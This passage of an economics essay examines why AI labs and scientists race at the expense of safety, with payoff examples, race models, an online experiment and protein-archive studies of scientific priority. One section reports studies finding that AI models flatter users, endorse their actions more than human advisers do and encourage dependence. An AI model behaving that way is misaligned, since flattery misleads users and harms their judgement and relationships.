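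Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Accidents are small compared with the clients' profits, so no firm reaches the point where it has nothing left to lose. Tsoy also assumes that clients pay for their accidents, and the main results do not count any further harm to consumers. Tsoy therefore makes a good case that competition helps once harm costs the seller money, but the model has little bearing on the firm that risks 1,000 billion dollars of other people's property.

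### The race to the top

Some people in the AI industry think that safety can benefit a company beyond lowering its accident costs. In what they call a "race to the top", customers, recruits and the press reward the safer company, and its rivals copy it to keep up. The best-known advocate of this idea is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept the job, he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

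Part of this is plausible. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company that keeps losing them has a reason to change even if its customers never notice. But recruits can reward a company only for what they can learn about it before they join. If those who care most about safety all choose the same company, its rivals will hire from those who care less. Amodei concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. He says the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He has an interest in the theory because it is his justification for founding Anthropic, and his evidence is his own account of how rivals reacted.

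There is little independent evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, as part of Amodei's plan to slow AI development. The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, reports that OpenAI said it would match the promise. This is the kind of imitation that Amodei describes, but OpenAI had recently had security incidents and had already tightened its controls, so it may not have needed Anthropic's example. In the same article, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who is also defending his own company, argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed an AI agent without asking rivals to do the same.

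The best evidence on customers is a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou 2026). Among people who ranked both, 59 per cent placed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness, and 66 per cent placed it above Google's Gemini. Despite this better reputation, Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of users, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini. Using Claude also seemed to increase trust in it. Of its users, 76 per cent ranked it among the three most trustworthy assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who knew of it but did not use it. However, people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, and rankings of trustworthiness do not necessarily reflect safety.

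Anthropic's own record is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints include deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, though he suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If rivals do copy the leader, they could drop their own safety commitments as easily as they could delay a model.

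### When buyers reward safety

Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for safety if they would bear the harm, but they can act on it only if they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Tsoy's travel agencies meet both conditions reasonably well, since they pay for the chatbot's mistakes and hear about them from angry customers.

Privacy meets the first condition but only partly the second. In a choice experiment, Zou found that users would pay about 11 dollars a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and about 3 dollars to keep the conversations out of AI training. The purchases were hypothetical, and only 18 per cent of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and this knowledge predicted behaviour better than worry did. Publishing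 clear information might therefore change behaviour more than raising alarm would.

Buyers may even reward a harmful product when it flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published a larger version in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants in three experiments, and again found that flattery made people less willing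 to repair a conflict.

People may still prefer a flattering AI system after trying the alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites several studies in which the effect of flattery on trust depended on the task and on how the system expressed agreement. Even so, a company that trains its models on users' ratings has a commercial reason to keep some flattery.

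Even well-informed buyers may not prevent harm to third parties. Someone who orders a fake sexual image knows exactly what the product does, but the harm falls on the person depicted. With a catastrophe, most customers cannot see the risk and also have little incentive to pay to reduce it. A business that uses an AI model to answer emails cannot tell from the emails whether the same model would help a terrorist start an epidemic. If the epidemic came, the business would suffer about equally whichever company's model it had bought. Paying more for a safer model would therefore barely reduce its own risk, and most of the benefit would go to others.

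## The race to be first

A company that would lose everything in a disaster may still rush if a rival could finish first. Suppose two firms are developing the same risky technology and the winner's prize is worth 100. Each firm can be careful or rush, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, there is no danger and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one rushes, it wins 80 per cent of the time but creates a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It expects 0.9 × 80, or 72, while its careful rival expects 0.9 × 20, or 18. If both rush, their chances are even again but the risk is 20 per cent, so each expects 0.8 × 50, or 40.

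| What a firm expects | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Firm rushes | 72 | 40 |

Rushing raises a firm's expected payoff from 50 to 72 if its rival holds back, and from 18 to 40 if its rival rushes. Both firms therefore rush, and each expects 40 when it could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both firms are patient and well informed, and neither would escape the disaster. A firm that rushes alone gains 22 and reduces its rival's payoff by 32, but only its own gain affects its decision.

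Now suppose each firm that rushes adds 40 percentage points of risk. Against a careful rival, a firm expects 0.6 × 80, or 48, from rushing and 50 from care. Against a rival that rushes, it expects 0.2 × 50, or 10, from rushing and 0.6 × 20, or 12, from care. Care is now the better choice in both cases, so the race stops without any agreement.

The change comes when each rusher adds 37.5 points of risk, because 0.625 × 80 is exactly 50. Just below that level, at 37 points, both firms still rush, run a 74 per cent risk of disaster and expect a payoff of 13 each. Shared danger does restrain rivals, but in this example far too late. Firms that thought a disaster worse than losing the race would stop rushing at a lower level of risk. If they counted it as a loss of 100, the change would come at about 17 points.

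### When the rival will rush anyway

In the example, a second rusher doubles the risk. Suppose instead that the first rusher creates the whole 40 per cent risk and a second adds nothing, perhaps because everything depends on whether the first finished system works safely. A lone rusher still expects 48, so a firm that trusts its rival will be careful. But if the rival is rushing, being careful brings 12 and rushing brings 0.6 × 50, or 30. Each firm therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, and the outcome can settle with both careful or both rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

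The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies this reasoning to superintelligent AI. Whoever builds the system first either controls it and wins, or loses control and causes a catastrophe for everyone. If winning has value *W* and the catastrophe does harm *C*, building while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below *W* / (*W* + *C*). For someone who thinks the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 per cent. Above that limit, both sides would keep an agreement not to build as long as each was confident that the other would too, so the difficult part would be verifying compliance rather than punishing violations.

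Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. A rival's disaster harms a developer whether or not it holds back, so the harm does not affect its choice. In the example, if one rusher creates a 90 per cent risk, joining a rushing rival brings 5 and holding back brings 2, so rushing is still the better choice. Tan argues that a larger catastrophe fails to deter the race and widens the range of cases in which rivals deploy a technology even though they expect to lose by it, which he calls the "suicide region".

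The two arguments differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, because he is describing a race that has already begun. He contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to start, and mutual restraint can last if they would lose more from the disaster than they would gain from the lead. The cancellation also depends on the second company to rush adding no risk. If several companies each train their own systems, and any of these could go wrong, a company that stops makes everyone safer. Tan's result probably fits the final stage of a race better than the years before it.

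### From patents to AI

Economists have modelled races since at least the late 1970s to study how competition affects the speed of invention. In the early models of Loury, and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, each firm decides once how much to invest in research. Later models let firms watch each other, so one may leap ahead or a laggard may give up. Drew Fudenberg co-wrote one of these patent-race papers in 1983. His 2026 paper with Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, points out that research in the older models creates no shared danger. A firm that lost the race lost its investment, but nobody else was harmed.

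*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) adds the risk of disaster to the race. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

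Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* if there are *n* teams. Gain and price balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

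or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, which makes it 80 per cent. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose complete safety.

This race becomes more dangerous when the two teams know more about their capabilities. If each team learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a weak team then knows that it must take risks to have any hope of winning. The chance is also 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader then keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. But these teams choose once, cannot respond to what the others do, and can become safer only by going more slowly.

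*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and the risk grows. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though they expect to lose, rather than gain, from someone reaching AGI. Dziuda explained why to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins."

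More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Cutting off funds or computing power therefore may not reduce the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer an explanation for executives who warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds everyone would free each company from having to match its rivals. This is plausible, but established companies may also ask for regulation to keep newcomers out, as some critics suspect.

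*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who each choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will later use against each other. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more likely to destroy them all. Unless the players choose at random, they all end up with the same level of restrictions in equilibrium, even if some fear the disaster more than others. The problem would then be structural, since replacing the head of one company with a more careful person would not make that company safer than its rivals.

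### Racing ahead of safety

Real companies can slow down, speed up again and watch what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this with two firms that can change speed at any time:

1. Each firm picks a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and the firms cannot influence it.
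3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per year given that none has happened yet. The hazard stays the same or grows as the distance increases.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

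In symbols, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

e^(*αA* − *βB*)

a year. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, meaning that both advance at speed *g* and stay level with it, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year without any danger. For a firm that discounts future profits at rate *r*, the value of pacing as a multiple of current annual profit is

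*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race instead, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β* a year, but they face the hazard. Take the simplest case, where the hazard is a constant *λ* anywhere above the threshold. It then works like an addition to the discount rate, because a firm that no longer exists collects nothing:

*R* = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth more when the bottom line of *P* is smaller than the bottom line of *R*. The discount rate appears in both and cancels, which leaves

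*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the yearly profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, so the hazard must exceed the cost of safety. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

For example, suppose *r* is 0.10, *α* − *β* is 0.04 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1 / (0.06 + *λ*), or about 14.3 years of current profit if the hazard is 1 per cent a year, 12.5 if it is 2 per cent and 11.1 if it is 3 per cent. Racing is therefore worth more than pacing only if the hazard is below 2 per cent a year.

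That is a high level of danger, since a hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. Anywhere below it, these two firms would rather race even if they could sign a binding contract to slow down, so their rivalry is not the problem. They race because they would lose only their profits in a disaster, and they don't count everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of these wider losses would find it easier to slow down.

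Faster safety research lowers the hazard above which the firms prefer pacing, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.4 per cent a year. Patience doesn't affect this threshold when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead, patient firms are more willing to pace, because they care more about the greater danger later in the race.

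### When pacing can last

Two firms may both prefer pacing and still fail to achieve it, because each must also find it worthwhile to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither firm would want to abandon on its own. In their main result, the strategies depend only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and there are two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie is not.
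- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With an *α* of 0.08 and a *β* of 0.04, the cutoffs in the example are 2 and 4 per cent a year.

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm benefits less from slowing down alone than from slowing down together with its rival. When both slow, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains because its rival also makes less progress. A leader that slows alone doesn't get that gain, so it needs a greater reduction in danger for slowing to be worthwhile. A firm that is level or behind achieves even less by slowing alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

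Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, much as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead, exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will race forever, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does better by letting it catch up. Firms can also keep pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Under somewhat broader assumptions about profits, and as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing.

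Pacing is much harder to start late. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so if capabilities are already far above the threshold, stopping means a long period of lost growth and continued danger. When capabilities are far enough above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing even if its rival would have cooperated.

Secrecy also weakens restraint. AI companies often use models internally for some time before releasing them. Suppose a firm's new model stays hidden from rivals for *L* years, and only then starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before anyone can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is one year, the lead is half a year's progress at full speed.

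Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper one it can survive any delay. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the limit at about eight years if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, but at only about eight months if it is 2.1 per cent, just above the lower cutoff. Firms with little to gain from pacing will therefore give it up at a modest level of secrecy. They might do better by letting an outside evaluator see their unreleased models.

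This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams make only one choice, after learning how strong everyone is. A team that finds its rival close behind can only respond by cutting its own safety. Firms that can keep adjusting can also use information to catch a rival that breaks an understanding, and the risk of getting caught discourages firms from breaking it.

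The model has only two firms, and both know the hazard. In practice, companies disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. If one firm put the hazard at 1 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent, the first would want to race and the second to pace, and being open about their capabilities would not resolve the disagreement. The cutoffs in the example are only 2 percentage points apart, and nobody can measure the hazard of a technology that does not yet exist nearly that accurately.

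### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a simulation of three AI laboratories to estimate how much of their hurry comes from competing with each other. The simulation covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on capabilities research. It spends another 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

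When the three laboratories race, each devotes half its computing power to capability research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three, at the level that maximises their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

To find out why they race, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is just the monthly discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. For a racing laboratory it is

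*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

With three laboratories (*N* = 3), the first term is 0.75 per cent. This is higher than under the common rule because of what Gan calls the hazard externality. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together, but it bears the whole loss from its own delay.

The second term comes from the contest. Gan sets *π*, the prize's share of the industry's final value, at 0.5. The number *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. This term adds 7.5 per cent and brings the total to about 8.3 per cent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

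Gan then removes the two forces separately. The number of months in the second row below follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| Simulation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
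| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the reduction to removing the contest.

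The order matters less for time. The contest accounts for 37 of the 51 extra months if it is counted first and about 32 if it is counted second. Neither force alone could produce an 18-month race.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that the 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes the size of the prize and the share of computing power that laboratories use for research, which he sets at half. Nobody has measured *κ*, so Gan chooses the value that makes racing laboratories settle on that share, which means he attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. The simulation therefore shows how strong the contest would need to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

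The results depend heavily on that choice. If *κ* is halved, the laboratories use 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research, finish in about 29 months and run a 49 per cent risk. If it is doubled, they use 95 per cent, the most the simulation allows, and finish in under 15 months with an 81 per cent risk.

The explanation also depends on the estimated danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality explains more than half. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push the simulated laboratories past the assumed speed, so a contest is no longer needed to explain it. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Gan reasonably replies that the chance should be higher in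 a simulation that assumes a full-speed takeoff, but readers who share the surveyed researchers' view have less reason to blame the contest.

The 69 months also depend heavily on what happens during a delay. In the simulation, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. Without such learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow development. The rule is also extreme, because it would cut capability research to almost nothing while computing power kept doubling every six months. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year gives a period of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, a much smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

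Gan's results on the number of competitors mostly agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two racing laboratories take about 28 months with a risk of 53 per cent, while four or five take less than 15 months with a risk of 81 per cent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates. He also finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published every finding immediately, because none could then get ahead.

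### Do people behave this way?

These models assume that decision-makers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how real people behaved in a simplified race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

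In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

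Players who made unsafe choices and then won or tied risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Someone in the 60 per cent group who played unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected a person's general willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task were not useful for predicting how they would race. The researchers added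 the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. That group chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. The increase was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allowed for other factors.

The rules of the game may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that move raises a player's earnings from 59 points to about 110. Even in the 90 per cent group, one unsafe move in nine creates only a 10 per cent chance of losing those earnings, so the player can still expect about 99 points on average, well above the 59 from playing safe.

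In analyses the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4. The effect was fairly consistent, but it fell just short of statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance. It fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a player would rush regardless of what the rival did.

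The evidence on falling behind, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead had often got there by playing unsafe, so the effect of their position is hard to separate from that of their habits. In the simplest regression that included position, those in front were if anything slightly more inclined to take risks. The expected pattern, in which those in front take fewer risks, appears only in a more complicated regression and only when both players had just chosen safety. That result is narrowly statistically significant, and only when the regression also accounts for each player's first move.

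Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen unsafe development without a rival. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and only if that player won or tied. A losing player kept everything earned along the way. No participant had to decide whether to endanger someone else to win, or whether to hold back when a rival's recklessness could ruin them both.

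## What scientists are rewarded for

Scientists also race, though usually for credit rather than a market, because, by convention, credit goes to whoever publishes first (the priority rule). Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. Jobs, grants and prizes depend on that recognition, so scientists who will never sell anything may still hurry to publish.

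### Why the first gets the credit

In a 1994 paper, which AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science* summarises, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why scientists are rewarded for published findings. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard or how well a scientist is working, so a funder that pays for effort may get little for its money. A scientist can also keep a finding private. Rewarding published findings addresses both problems, because scientists can claim credit only by telling everyone what they found. Most researchers could not live on such an uncertain reward, so they also receive a salary.

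The reward goes to the first discoverer because a second discovery of the same thing adds little, as Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) point out in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*. They also explain that scientists can't simply sell their findings, because buyers want to know what a finding is before they pay, and once they know, they have little reason to pay. Patents reduce this problem for new devices and processes, but they work less well for basic research, whose uses even the discoverer may not foresee.

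However, the priority rule can reward speed too much. If one team finishes a month before another, the public gets the finding a month earlier, but a strict priority rule gives the winners credit for the whole discovery. It makes no difference to the public which team gets the credit, so the winners' gain is mostly the losers' loss. The same happens when a travel agency takes customers from its rivals, but the scientific contest also rewards haste instead of safety.

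### The price of a six-month review

Suppose a team has a finding that might be dangerous and is considering a six-month safety review before publishing. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone else publishes first, the chance of losing priority during the review is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If losing priority would mean 30 per cent less credit, the review reduces the team's expected credit by 0.26 × 0.30, or about 8 per cent.

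A conscientious team might well accept that loss of credit, even though the review mostly benefits strangers. But the loss grows with competition. If the monthly chance of being beaten were 15 per cent, the team would lose its priority 62 per cent of the time, and the review would reduce its expected credit by about 19 per cent.

A team that never publishes gives up all the credit, so it loses far more than a team that only pauses. The priority rule therefore leaves scientists some room to pause but very little to keep their work secret.

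### When withholding looks like misconduct

Scientists also expect one another to share what they find. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, called this norm "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Findings belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the esteem. Merton wrote that secrecy is the "antithesis" of this norm. His example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's talent, but the writer Aldous Huxley, whom Merton quotes, considered such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton added that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the discoverer has no ulterior motive.

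A scientist who withholds a finding for safety reasons loses the credit for it and may also look like a bad colleague. Explaining the decision properly could mean revealing the finding.

The norm of sharing results is much weaker before publication, when sharing could help a rival finish first. In a survey of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, 80 per cent said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them. Outsiders who might have noticed a danger therefore tend to see the work only after publication, when it is too late to withhold it.

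### What it costs to be beaten

That survey comes from Hill and Stein (2025), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, which measured how much scientists lose when another team publishes first. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. Journals require scientists to deposit a structure there before publication, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. If two teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's, they must have been racing, even if neither knew it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

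The beaten papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, mostly because they appeared in less prestigious journals. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, or 44 per cent of the total. The beaten scientists' later work also received 20 per cent fewer citations. The drop was 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans.

The winners were not a random sample, but experience and prestige were weak predictors of who would win, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Reputation had more influence on citations after the race. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got 46 per cent. A famous team therefore risks less by doing a safety review than a young scientist trying to make a name does.

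Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project.

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a beaten paper is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a beaten paper | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of citations by the scientists' estimates, but only 0.6 per cent by the records. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the survey described a paper good enough for a top journal. For similar papers in the archive, the chance of being beaten was 8 per cent and the loss about 14 per cent, so the expected loss was still only about 1 per cent. Scientists may therefore refuse a delay that would lose them few citations on average, and giving them accurate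 figures might help even if the rewards stayed the same.

Some teams learned before depositing anything that another team had beaten them. Those that carried on had less reason to hurry, since they could no longer be first. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after depositing, and they were more likely to add further structures and to write about what the protein did.

### How competition affects quality

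In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether racing to publish first lowers the quality of research. In their model, working longer on a project improves it but raises the chance that a rival will publish first. Important questions attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts that scientists would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality by how detailed the experimental data were and how well the model of the structure fitted them. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures more than two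 months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To test whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive, and who published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals. These groups cared less about being first, but they would have met the same technical difficulties. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, though less steeply, and they did not finish important structures sooner. The difference between these groups and other scientists suggests that competition speeds up high-potential projects by more than four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

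An experiment also suggests that scientists rush their work when they expect a rival. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would spend finishing a project. Those told they almost certainly had no rival said 17 months on average, while those told they almost certainly had one said 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of care. The results were broadly similar among more than 8,000 researchers across several fields, though fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

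Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by starting from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Careers that select for poor methods

Careless methods can spread without anyone deciding to be careless, if those methods help laboratories publish more. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a process like evolution, in which laboratories that publish more are more likely to train the people who run the next generation of laboratories, and those people take the methods with them.

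In their model, laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Suppose each laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses and correctly detects 80 of the 100 true ones. A careful laboratory wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, so about 36 per cent of its positive results are wrong. A laboratory that makes the least effort the model allows wrongly confirms about two-thirds of the false hypotheses, or 600, so about 88 per cent of its positive results are wrong. But it has 680 positive results to publish, compared with the careful laboratory's 125, and it finishes its studies faster. When new laboratories copy the most productive ones, effort falls with each generation.

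Nobody in the model cheats or plans ahead. According to RealKM's *The natural selection of bad science*, a summary of the paper, replication slows the decline but does not stop it, because some laboratories escape detection unless others repeat every study several times.

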